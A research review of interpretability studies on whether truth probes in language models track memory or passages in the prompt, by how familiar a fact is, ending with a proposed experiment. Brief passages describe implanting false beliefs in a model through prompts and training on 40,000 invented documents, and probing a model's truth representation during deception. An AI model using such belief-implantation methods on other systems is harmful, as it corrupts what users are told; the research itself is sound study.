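Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, used passages that directly support or contradict an answer. They asked four instruction-trained models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, to support a statement and then to refute it, with and without a passage in the prompt. Labels told them which of the two replies was true. Subtracting the activations for the false reply from those for the true one gave a *truth vector* for each statement, and the researchers measured the angle between the vectors with and without the passage:

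θ = arccos[(v_c · v_nc) / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_nc‖)]

Here v_c is the truth vector with context and v_nc the one without it.

The two vectors were almost at right angles in the early layers. The angle between them was smallest in the middle layers, around layer 15 in Llama 3.1 and Mistral and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. After that, it usually stayed about the same.

The exceptions included passages from ConflictQA, a dataset with two versions of each passage, one that agrees with a model's memory and one that contradicts it. With contradicting passages, the angle was consistently larger than with agreeing ones, and it grew again in the later layers of three of the four models.

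Contradicting passages averaged 82 words and agreeing passages 51, but length does not seem to explain the difference in how far they turned the truth vector. In the last layer of Llama 3.1, contradicting passages turned it 18 to 22 degrees further than random text of the same length did. Agreeing passages turned it between 7.5 degrees less and 2.5 degrees more than random text did. A more serious problem is that the passages may not have contradicted these models' memories at all, because ConflictQA was built around what larger models knew.

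The angle between the truth vectors with and without a passage doesn't show whether a readout follows memory or the passage. In the toy model with separate signals, the truth vector without a passage points along the memory direction u. If memory is right, the vector becomes a·u + b·v with an agreeing passage and a·u − b·v with a contradicting one. Both are at the same angle from u, arctan(b/a), even though the passages contradict each other. The angle is 27 degrees for popular facts (a = 3, b = 1.5) and 72 degrees for obscure ones (a = 0.5, b = 1.5). In every case, a readout along u follows memory and a readout along v follows the passage.

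The toy model reproduces the larger angle for contradicting passages if the directions u and v are 60 degrees apart instead of 90, so that the two signals overlap. For popular facts, an agreeing passage then turns the truth vector by 19 degrees and a contradicting one by 30, and a readout along u still follows memory in both cases. For obscure facts, the angles are 46 and 101 degrees. Since 101 is more than 90, the same readout follows the contradicting passage. But Adarsh and colleagues report average angles, which do not show how many statements crossed 90 degrees or whether the obscure ones did.

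The length of the truth vector measures how far apart the true and false replies are. If the signals overlap, passages that agree with the model's memory should also lengthen this vector, and contradicting passages should shorten it. In the last layer, the vector was longer with agreeing passages than with contradicting ones in every model except SmolLM3, the smallest of the four. The differences were modest, and neither the length nor the angle consistently predicted how a passage changed the models' output probabilities.

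*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) compares a model's average activations on questions alone with its average activations on the same questions after a conflicting passage, and finds the layer where the angle between the two averages is largest. Adding a multiple of the difference between these averages to the model's activations makes it answer from the passage more often and from memory less often. Computing this difference requires no true/false labels, but it marks the presence of a conflicting passage rather than whether a statement is true. It could still help show whether a truth readout changes when the model's answer does.

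### From plain statements to passages and false prompts

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that truth probes fitted to simple statements transferred well to questions, including questions whose prompts contained worked examples, some of them wrong, and questions that the model had to answer from a passage. They used four kinds of probe, fitted with labels on statements about cities, inventors, chemical symbols and similar topics.

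This suggests that a readout fitted on memory can also detect what a passage supports. But accuracy on passage-based questions can't show whether a readout follows the passage or the model's memory unless the two disagree. When both give the true answer, a readout scores well by following either one.

Their tests of negation matter here because the error scores depend on how a model represents a denial. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, probes fitted on positive statements failed on negative versions of the same statements for all six topics. In the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, they succeeded on all six, though success only meant doing better than chance. Schouten and colleagues included both correct and incorrect versions when fitting their probes, which should have reduced the problem. Even so, larger and newer models may handle a false denial more consistently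 than Llama 2 did.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false claims. One method was to put the claim in the prompt, with several paragraphs of supporting detail. For each claim, they had another model write 20 versions and kept the most convincing one. Another method was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true. They then tested the model's behaviour and used linear probes to compare its activations for the false claims with those for true statements. The comparison requires knowing which statements are true, so it isn't label-free.

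Prompting changed the model's behavior. For example, when it was told that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it could use the wrong temperature when writing software for an oven. But it often gave up prompted claims when another model argued against them, and its activations for these claims could still be distinguished from those for facts it had learned. The researchers conclude that the model still represented the claims as false.

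That is closer to following memory than the Llama 2 results are, but the two can be reconciled. A false prompt could raise a claim's score, but not as high as a true statement's. The claim would then look partly accepted in one experiment and distinguishable from real knowledge in the other.

Slocum and colleagues also grouped the claims by plausibility. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, so it had no memory to contradict. Others were about recent events, technical details (Roman concrete repairing itself with methane) or basic science (gravity following an inverse cube law). After the model was trained on invented documents, plausible claims resembled real knowledge inside the model, while claims that contradicted basic science stayed distinct. The difference seems to depend on how firmly the model had learned the original fact. However, training changes the model's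 memory, so the result may not apply to a passage in the prompt.

### When a user supplies the wrong answer

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a conflict item. A model first answers a factual question. The user then asks again, agrees, or says the model is wrong and supplies a different answer, which may be right or wrong. The model then answers a second time.

Tran used two readouts of the model's current answer. One was a probe fitted with labels on whether the model's first answers were correct, then applied unchanged to its second answers. The other was P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked to choose between "true" and "false" for its own answer. P(True) counts as a label-free readout, although it uses the model's output and not its activations.

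The table shows how the two readouts changed between the first and second answer, for Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA.

| First and second answers | User's message | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | Asks again | +0.38 | +0.01 |
| Wrong, then wrong | Supplies a wrong answer | +0.27 | -0.17 |
| Wrong, then right | Supplies the right answer | +0.64 | +0.15 |
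| Right, then wrong | Supplies a wrong answer | -0.35 | -0.85 |

The last row is the closest to a case where a false passage changes the model's answer. The model answered correctly from memory, then switched to the user's wrong answer. When asked to judge that new answer, the model rated it as false, and P(True) fell sharply. A readout that followed the prompt would have rated it as true.

P(True) also remained good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. On 195 questions where the user supplied a wrong answer, its score was 0.852 before the user's message and 0.862 after it (0.5 is chance). The frozen probe's score on questions it had not been fitted on fell from 0.848 to 0.649.

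Tran interprets the frozen probe as tracking whichever answer the model keeps, because the probe's score rose even when the model repeated a mistake. This shows that the probe was not tracking truth, but it could still have been tracking memory, since the answer a model remembers can be wrong.

The probe's figures in the table may be misleading because they come from the same questions that Tran used to fit it. The probe separated right and wrong first answers perfectly on those questions, so wrong answers started with scores near 0 and right ones with scores near 1. Almost any change in the activations would then raise the scores of the wrong answers and lower those of the right ones. This alone could produce the pattern in the frozen probe's column.

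Fitting the probe on some questions and testing it on others removes most of this problem. The rise for repeated mistakes was then 0.32 on Qwen2.5-7B, slightly smaller than before but still clear, and 0.20 on Llama 3 8B. The effect was indistinguishable from zero on Qwen2-7B and negative on Mistral-7B and Phi-4. On Qwen2.5-14B, it was negative when the user asked again and positive when the user agreed. The held-out test covered only repeated mistakes, so it doesn't show whether the probe's drop in the last row is real.

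The comparison was also exploratory. Before collecting data, Tran predicted that the frozen probe would identify right answers after misleading messages better than the model's stated confidence would. The difference was only 0.06 and could have been due to chance.

A user's objection differs from a passage because it adds social pressure and because the model's first answer stays in the conversation, where a readout could pick it up. Tran also gave models retrieved sentences, but to test whether they corrected mistakes, not to compare readout results. Tran describes another 2026 experiment in which two language models talked to each other, and one model's assertion could shift the other's internal representation of whether a claim was true.

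### Neither popularity nor prior confidence has been tested

In all of these experiments, information in the prompt affected what the researchers measured inside the model or the model's judgment of its own answer. The effect was only partial in the experiments that could show whether it was complete. The Llama 2 probes did not clearly classify denied facts as true or false, prompted falsehoods remained distinguishable from real knowledge, and P(True) was low for false answers that the model had just adopted. These results are evidence against readouts always following memory or always following the passage, though they come from different models and kinds of readout.

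None of the experiments sorts facts by popularity. The closest substitutes are the comparison between science facts and unseen pictures, which has too many confounds, and the plausibility groups in *Believe It or Not*. But a claim's plausibility is different from the popularity of its subject. For example, Dustin Johnson is a famous golfer, but the false claim that he turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 is easy to believe.

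Prior confidence has received little more attention. Tran recorded the models' confidence in their first answers, but grouped the changes in the readouts by whether the answers were right and whether they changed. Tran also tested whether the frozen probe's earlier score for a repeated mistake predicted which mistakes would survive when the user supplied the right answer. On three models the ranking scores were 0.39, 0.49 and 0.62, none clearly different from guessing. Tran left out PopQA, the dataset with page views for every subject, because problems with answer formats and automatic marking caused several models to score zero on it.

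## Do truth readouts behave differently on familiar and unfamiliar facts?

Yes, but the difference is clearest between answers a model recalls and answers it makes up, and a recalled answer can be wrong. Most of the evidence comes from probes fitted with labels, on questions with no contradicting passage. This evidence is still relevant to the split hypothesis, because a readout can follow memory only if memory leaves a signal in the activations.

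### Recalled errors look like recalled facts

Training text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago, so a model may wrongly answer that he was born there. It may also say that Brenda Johnston, about whom it knows nothing, was born in Portland. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) call the first kind of error an *associated hallucination*, because the model draws on something it learned about the subject. The second is an *unassociated hallucination*, a guess that hardly depends on who the subject is.

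Researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as an associated hallucination. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

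They then tested how well several detectors could separate correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the scores for Llama (0.5 is chance).

| What the detector uses | Correct answers against associated errors | Correct answers against unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last word | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last word to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
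| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views (last row) contain no information about the answer, yet they separate correct answers from unassociated errors almost as well as the activations do. A readout in the other rows could therefore seem to detect truth when it only detects how well known the subject is.

Cheang and colleagues also sorted Llama's answers by the subject's popularity.

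| Popularity of the subject | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Suppose a readout detects only recall, so that it scores correct answers and associated errors as true and unassociated errors as false. It would classify 99% of answers correctly in the lowest group and 86% in the highest. Those are good results for a truth readout, even though it would miss every associated error. Such errors are far more common for popular subjects.

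The study covers only two models and four kinds of fact about people. The researchers also chose the associated errors for their strong dependence on the subject's name, which explains some of their similarity to correct answers. As a check, they disrupted the activations at the name and at the last word instead of blocking attention. Correct answers and associated errors again reacted similarly, and unassociated errors reacted less.

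### How a model registers that it knows a subject

Models seem to have specific features for recognising a subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They counted a film, song, city or basketball player as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the middle layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, some features were active almost exclusively on known subjects and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. For example, the film title "12 Angry Men" activated a known-subject feature, while the invented title "20 Angry Men" activated an unknown-subject feature.

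These features affect whether the model answers a question. Strengthening the unknown-subject feature in the smaller Gemma 2 chat model made it refuse almost every question about unknown subjects, and could even make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-subject feature made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist.

The unknown-subject feature also reduced later heads' attention to the subject's name. Those heads normally carry facts about the subject to the end of the prompt, where CCS and many other probes read the activations. This could plausibly make memory signals weaker on obscure subjects, as in the toy model, where the signal strength for those subjects was set to 0.5 instead of 3.

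A method without labels can pick up familiarity too. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names. One of the measures was how concentrated a layer's activity is:

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ², and concentration = Σᵢ pᵢ²

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i. The concentration is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity, and 0.001 if 1,000 neurons share it equally. Using the better of this measure and a related one, Brzezinka separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with scores of 0.97 to 1.00, before the models began to answer.

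The same measures were poor at separating right from wrong answers about the famous athletes. In the largest model they scored 0.68, about the same as a simple measure of uncertainty over the first word of the answer (0.70). A probe fitted with labels reached 0.93, which hints at a separate signal for correctness. However, there were only 42 famous athletes, and the model was wrong about nine. With the labels shuffled at random, the best layer still scored 0.74.

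Contrast pairs should give CCS some protection against mistaking familiarity for truth. The "yes" and "no" versions of "Did Gus Trikonis direct *Supercock*?" mention the same film and person, so a signal that only reflects whether the model knows them should mostly cancel out. Methods that score single statements lack this protection. Methods that compare two different names lack it too, because one name may be more familiar than the other. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that in about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, the name it gave was more popular than the correct one. A readout that favored familiar names would tend to rate these wrong answers as true.

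### Strong associations without popularity

Popularity and association usually go together, but Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) varied association alone in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people and trained small models on descriptions of half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined details such as birth city; otherwise these were random. As ρ rose, linear probes and measures based on output probabilities became worse at detecting wrong answers. They also trained models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, and those models said it less often when ρ was high. Larger models, up to a billion parameters, did no better.

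This is stronger evidence about causes than the study of Llama and Mistral, because the researchers controlled the associations. It also shows how a model can produce what looks like a memory of a person it has never encountered, possibly from a surname alone.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. For each question, they took the Wikipedia articles that mention the subject or the model's answer and calculated the share that mention both. The detectors performed worse as this share increased, and most were barely better than guessing in the group with the largest shares.

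This share differs from popularity. If an obscure composer appears in 5 articles and the composer's village in 6, with 4 in common, the share is 4 of the 7 articles that mention either, or 57%. If a famous politician appears in 20,000 articles and a large city in 50,000, with 2,000 in common, the share is only 3%. An obscure subject can therefore have a strong association with one particular answer. Huang and colleagues also counted confident errors about little-known subjects. Both findings show that low page views don't guarantee a weak memory signal. If readouts do behave differently on different facts, the difference may follow association more closely than popularity.

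### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions

The studies so far compared questions about familiar and unfamiliar subjects. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, instead varied the familiarity of other statements and checked whether verdicts on true statements changed. They tested 21 open models, with about 3 to 72 billion parameters, on statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings. The familiar statements came from fiction, such as one placing the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. The unfamiliar statements used synthetic names, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. The models assigned lower probabilities to the synthetic names than to the fictional ones.

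A *retraction* occurs when a true statement counts as true before the change but not after it. The retraction rate is the number of retractions divided by the number of true statements that counted as true before the change. For example, if 80 of 100 true statements count as true before the change and 20 of those 80 no longer do afterward, the rate is 25%.

The researchers put 100 fictional or synthetic statements in the prompt, then asked whether a real statement was true, false or neither. For cities, the median retraction rate was 51% to 53% with synthetic statements and 17% to 27% with fictional ones. For word meanings, it was 49% to 67% with synthetic statements and 29% to 34% with fictional ones. The difference was smaller for medical treatments.

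The effects are large, but the added statements don't contradict the ones being tested. Whether Norminsk is in Jamoates has no bearing on whether Surat is in India. A model may also choose "neither" more often after reading 100 meaningless sentences, so the result doesn't show that it accepted them.

The second experiment, on probing, used no passage. The researchers fitted a probe with labels, then relabelled the fictional or synthetic statements as true and fitted it again. The model's activations for the real statements stayed the same, and only the probe changed. A retraction here therefore measures how sensitive the probe is to its training labels, not how a readout reacts to new information in a prompt.

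The probe's retraction rates were low. The table combines the counts from all 21 models. The last row is a control in which the researchers labeled random activations as true.

| What the new labels counted as true | Cities | Medical treatments | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic statements with realistic letter patterns | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Synthetic statements with letter patterns from fiction | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
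| Fictional statements | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Random activations | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar statements generally cause more instability. The prompting results support this, but the probe results support it only for medical treatments, where the random activations had the same effect as the synthetic statements. For cities, the familiar fictional statements caused more than twice as many retractions as the synthetic ones.

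The type of probe mattered much more than familiarity. With mass-mean probing, random activations caused retraction rates of 40% for cities, 54% for medical treatments and 79% for word meanings. The researchers attribute these rates to the method's reliance on averages, which unusual data can easily shift.

The study has only exploratory evidence for the split hypothesis, which concerns the familiarity of the tested fact. The researchers grouped the retracted statements and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 describe what each group had in common. The descriptions included rare or obscure concepts, such as "ptomaine", for 15 of the 21 models, but the instructions had suggested looking for rarity and familiarity. Comparing retraction rates by word frequency would be more convincing.

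### Evidence of a signal beyond familiarity

Wu and Wei (2026) provide the strongest evidence that probes detect more than familiarity. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, they fitted probes with up to a million labelled statements, arranged in pairs. In one pair, the true statement is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, and the false one is that he served in the Marine Corps. Both are about Darnell, so familiarity with him cannot separate them. The probes still scored 0.82 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 0.94 on the largest (72 billion).

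Each false statement in the pairs uses an answer that is true of someone else, so the model may not particularly associate that answer with the subject. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the model remembers a connection between the two, rather than whether the statement is true. Such a probe would accept the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago, because he is associated with the city. The scores also combine all subjects, so they don't show whether the probes work worse on obscure ones.

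The study does give a reason to treat the low scores for associated errors with caution. Wu and Wei found that a probe's error, which is 1 minus its score, depends on the number of labels D and the model's size N in billions of parameters:

E = F + (0.5 − F) · B / (B + D√N)

F is the lowest error the probe can reach with unlimited labels. For truth probes on Qwen2.5, F is about 0.15 × N^(−0.22) and B is 3,400. For a model with 7.6 billion parameters, the predicted score is about 0.75 with 2,000 labels and 0.90 with a million. The probes that scored at most 0.69 on Llama's associated errors had only 2,000 training examples, so more labels might have improved them. The improvement could be smaller than the formula suggests, because these probes were a simpler type that approaches its limit with fewer labels.

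Earlier work found that training a probe on more varied data also helps it work on new datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone and got 82% accuracy on new questions from that set, but an average of only 54% on eight other datasets. A probe trained on more than 40 datasets reached about 70% on kinds of task not in its training data. This suggests that some of the truth signal is common to many subjects. But the false answers came from the datasets or from other models, so probably few of them were the tested model's own mistaken memories.

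Besides features for known and unknown subjects, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma chat model that separated the model's own right and wrong answers with a score of 0.73. The feature was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The test included subjects the model barely knew, so the feature may mainly detect missing knowledge. Checking this would require a separate test on errors the model recalls confidently.

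### A weak memory signal or a passage signal?

A low score for the correct answer on an obscure fact can have at least two explanations. The model may have no memory of the fact, or the readout may be following a passage that contradicts it. The table gives invented scores for the two people in the *Supercock* example, where 1 means "true" and 0 means "false". The passage in this example names David Nutter as the director.

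| Situation | Trikonis, no passage | Trikonis, with passage | Nutter, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, and the readout follows it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Memory, but the readout follows the passage | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| No memory, and the passage has no effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No memory, and the readout follows the passage | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The second and fourth rows have identical scores once the passage is in the prompt, but the readout switches from memory to the passage only in the second. In the fourth, the model has no memory of the fact for the passage to override. A mix of popular facts from the first row and obscure facts from the fourth would therefore only appear to show a split between following memory and following context.

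The third row can produce a similar illusion. Many readouts classify every statement as true or false, however close the score is to 0.5, and Canavan and colleagues found that label-free methods often fail to give middling scores to questions the model can't answer. Suppose a readout follows memory on every popular fact and gives random verdicts on obscure ones. It would agree with the passage on none of the popular facts and half of the obscure ones, a difference of 50 percentage points, even though the passage influenced none of the verdicts.

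A missing memory is also hard to identify from a single wrong answer, because a model may store a fact but fail to retrieve it under one phrasing. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, asked each question in up to 30 equivalent ways and found that about ten were usually enough for a stable classification. If any version got the correct answer, they treated the knowledge as accessible. If none did and the model never expressed uncertainty, they called the error a confabulation. Signals inside the model were more informative about confabulations than signals in its output, so a readout may help detect a missing memory even when the model's answer sounds confident. But confabulations can also include false memories that the model repeats under every phrasing, so consistent failure does not prove that the model has no memory signal.

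Some evidence suggests that conflict with a passage affects a model's activations differently from a lack of knowledge. *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect conflicts between memory and a passage in Llama 3 8B were largely ineffective at detecting hallucinations. Their accuracy on hallucinations fell in layers 15 to 25, where they detected conflicts best. This is consistent with two separate signals, but a probe can fail on a new task for many reasons, including differences in the prompts.

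On popular facts, the ambiguity is about truth instead. If a model wrongly remembers that Obama was born in Chicago and a passage correctly gives Honolulu, a readout that follows memory will score the passage's answer as false. The split hypothesis predicts this behavior for a popular subject, even though the score is wrong.

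## What experiment would show whether readouts split by popularity?

The experiment would pair popular and obscure facts that a model has been shown to know with equally convincing false passages, then check which answer a single fixed readout marks as true. As of early December 2026, no study on arXiv appears to have done this, whether comparing facts by popularity or by the model's prior confidence. In the two closest studies, Schouten and colleagues applied label-free probes to statements that followed an affirmed or denied fact, but did not measure how well known the facts were. Adarsh and colleagues used passages meant to contradict a model's memory, but they used labels to compute their truth vectors and took their questions from the part of ConflictQA that has no page-view data.

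### Could an existing dataset answer the question?

The other part of ConflictQA comes from PopQA, which does have page views. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, built a separate version for each of eight models, in four steps:

1. The model answers a question with no passage and writes a paragraph supporting its answer.
2. The researchers choose a rival answer, and ChatGPT writes a fluent paragraph supporting that one.
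3. Another model checks that each paragraph supports its answer.
4. The first model reads its own paragraph and answers again. The researchers drop the question if the answer changes.

For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 8,027 of PopQA's 14,267 questions passed all the checks. The sample record in the project's code repository, *LLM Knowledge Conflict*, has a popularity value of 142, so the data seem to retain these values. Researchers could restore any missing values by matching the questions to PopQA.

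The same record shows why a simple reanalysis would mislead. From memory, the model answered that George Rankin was a photographer, while the passage correctly describes him as a political figure. Xie and colleagues used a passage supporting the true answer whenever the model's answer from memory was wrong, and one supporting a false answer of the same type whenever it was right. Models are right more often about popular subjects, so most passages about popular subjects are false and most about obscure ones are true.

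Suppose a model's memory answer is correct on 80% of popular questions and 20% of obscure ones. A readout that always detected the truth would label the memory answer true at those same rates. It would therefore seem to follow memory on popular questions and context on obscure ones, even though it followed neither.

Keeping only the questions that the model initially answered correctly removes this problem. Llama 2 got 24.1% of PopQA right, so if the checks removed right and wrong answers at similar rates, roughly 1,900 of its 8,027 questions would remain, which is enough for a pilot study.

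A conclusive test needs a new set of questions, because this experiment would still have two weaknesses. First, the false answers are not matched for plausibility. For example, one passage gives Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France. Second, the fourth step is weak evidence of memory, because a model that accepts almost any fluent passage will also repeat an answer it has just read. When Llama 2 saw only contradicting passages, its memorization ratio was 2.6%.

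### Choosing the questions

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used a stricter filter, counting an answer as a model's belief only if the model chose it under every rewording of the question and rejected the alternative. The same rule works here, as long as the answer must also be correct. For example, researchers could ask each question in five ways with no passage and keep it only if the model is right every time. This keeps a model's ignorance of obscure facts from being mistaken for a preference for the passage.

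Some correct answers are guesses. The models in *When Not to Trust Language Models* guessed from names, and they also often gave the most common answer for the type of question, such as "red" for a color. It is therefore best to leave out questions about countries, colors and sports.

Researchers should choose the questions before the model sees any passage. Adarsh and colleagues kept only statements on which a model followed their instructions in all four prompts. Llama 3.1 followed the instructions 51% of the time with ConflictQA's contradicting passages, compared with 73% without them. If a passage disrupts popular and obscure facts to different degrees, filtering afterward could remove the cases that matter.

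The model's confidence can still vary across the remaining questions. It may rank the right name first under all five wordings with a probability of 0.5 or 0.99. Researchers could measure confidence by the agreement among 20 sampled answers, then select equal numbers of questions from four groups: popular facts with high confidence, popular facts with low confidence, obscure facts with high confidence, and obscure facts with low confidence.

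Balancing the groups makes the effects of popularity and confidence easier to separate. If the two had a correlation of 0.7 across the questions, the experiment would need about twice as many questions to estimate each effect as precisely as it would if they were uncorrelated.

### Passages and rival answers

Each question should appear with no passage, an agreeing passage, a contradicting passage and an irrelevant one. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) applies the same principle in a benchmark that fixes the question and changes only the context, so that any change in score comes from the context. For *Supercock*, the passages could be:

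| Passage | Example |
|---|---|
| Agreeing | The director of *Supercock* is Gus Trikonis. |
| Contradicting | The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter. |
| Irrelevant | A sentence of similar length about an unrelated subject |
| Irrelevant, with the rival's name | David Nutter has directed many television episodes. |

The sentence in the last row checks for name matching. If a readout moves toward Nutter as much after this sentence as after the contradicting one, it is probably responding to his name rather than to a claim about the film.

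The ordinary irrelevant passage should not contain any name that could answer the question. Xie and colleagues gave Llama 2 a single irrelevant passage on a similar topic and included an answer based on it among the options. The model chose that answer 92.4% of the time and the answer from its own memory only 6.3% of the time.

The rival answers for popular and obscure subjects should be about equally well known, since a rival's own fame can affect the result. They should also be equally plausible. David Fincher, for example, is a believable director for *The Dark Knight*, unlike someone who died in the 1950s.

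The plausibility of a passage that contradicts a model's memory can greatly affect the model's accuracy. Sun and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage it was given. Its accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly.

The passages should also match in length. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its memory and one contradicting it. ChatGPT chose the contradicting passage's answer 56.7% of the time when both passages were complete, but 18.8% when the contradicting passage contained only the answer.

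To avoid a ceiling, a pilot can then find a wording that changes the readout's result only some of the time.

### Fitting and freezing the readouts

Researchers should fit each label-free method separately on popular questions, obscure questions and an equal mix, then apply each probe, unchanged, to held-out questions from all four groups. The probe fitted on the mix is the main test because, in the toy model, probes fitted separately on popular and obscure facts seemed to show a split although each followed only one source. The other two probes show how much the result depends on the fitting set. Canavan and colleagues warn that evaluations on idealized datasets may have made such methods look better than they are, which is another reason to vary the fitting set.

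*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of truth probes and deception, also recommends scoring one frozen direction across all conditions and reporting the results beside those of refitted probes. The frozen direction's score can change only if the model's activations change, while a refitted probe's score can also change because the new fit picks up a different feature.

The fitting prompts also matter because the truth, the model's memory and the answer it is about to give are all the same on questions it answers correctly with no passage. A probe fitted on those questions could be reading any of the three. In the deception study, probes fitted only on prompts where the model played an ally still read the true answer in the middle layers, but gave the reverse in later ones. Researchers should therefore test several layers and repeat the fitting on prompts with passages, half of them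 agreeing with the model's memory and half contradicting it.

Researchers can choose the readout's sign on questions without a passage, so that the remembered answer scores higher than the rival on most of them. They should then keep that sign for every group and every passage.

If the readout matches the remembered answer on only about half of the passage-free questions, those questions don't justify either sign. The readout may still follow passages. If it does, we can choose the sign using passages that agree with the remembered answer, because memory and context favor the same answer there. We could also choose it with the method based on joined statements, which *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) describes as completely unsupervised.

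Researchers should fit CCS from many random starting points, such as the 30 used in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, and report every result, because an average could mislead. If half of the probes always followed memory and half always followed the passage, the average would be 50% in every group, even though no probe was guessing. Probes with random weights, which Farquhar and colleagues used as a baseline, show what the procedure produces without fitting.

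### What a single accuracy score hides

Suppose every remembered answer is correct and every passage is false. A readout that follows memory on popular questions and the passage on obscure ones then gets only the popular questions right, so its overall accuracy equals the share of popular questions in the test set.

| Readout | Half popular | 80% popular | Popular only | Obscure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
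| Perfect split | 50% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Right 80% of the time in both groups | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The split readout looks like guessing when popular and unpopular questions are evenly mixed, but like a good truth probe when 80% of the questions are popular. Only the last two columns distinguish the three readouts.

Choosing the sign by overall accuracy makes this worse. If 20% of the questions were popular, the split readout would score 20%, and a researcher who reversed the sign would report 80%. The readout would then appear to follow the passage on popular facts and memory on obscure ones, which is the opposite of what it does.

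### The regression

A regression can estimate the effects of popularity and confidence together. Let M be the event that the readout gives the remembered answer a higher score than the rival. Let P be the logarithm of the subject's page views and K the model's confidence without a passage, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

log[Pr(M) / (1 − Pr(M))] = β₀ + β₁P + β₂K + Σₜ Tₜ(γₜ + δₜP + εₜK)

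Tₜ is 1 if the prompt contains passage type t (agreeing, contradicting or irrelevant) and 0 otherwise. Prompts with no passage are the baseline, so β₁ and β₂ give the effects of popularity and confidence there. The coefficients δₜ and εₜ show how each type of passage changes those effects. For contradicting passages (t = c), the right-hand side becomes

(β₀ + γ_c) + (β₁ + δ_c)P + (β₂ + ε_c)K

If the split hypothesis is right, δ_c should be positive. If confidence drives the split, ε_c should be positive. Each should also be larger than the matching coefficient for irrelevant passages. Otherwise, popularity or confidence may only make the readout less sensitive to any added text.

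However, the coefficient can be positive without a split. Suppose β₁ + δ_c is 1.4 and two questions have average confidence, but one is popular (P = 1) and the other obscure (P = −1). If β₀ + γ_c is 0, the readout follows memory 80% of the time on the popular question and 20% on the obscure one, which is a split. If β₀ + γ_c is 2, it follows memory 97% and 65% of the time. Popularity has the same effect on the log-odds in both cases, but in the second the readout usually follows memory on both questions.

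Jeripity Venkata used a similar regression for spoken answers, with page views as the only predictor and an adjustment for repeated use of the same question. The omitted factors listed in that study include question type and the popularity of the false answer. This regression should include both, as well as how often the fact changes, because that may matter more than popularity.

### How many questions?

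Suppose the readout backs memory on 60% of popular conflict items and 40% of obscure ones. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of questions needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6] / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 95

The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With 95 questions, an observed rate of 60% has a margin of error of just under 10 points, so it is barely distinguishable from 50%. Distinguishing 55% from 45% would take about 390 questions per group.

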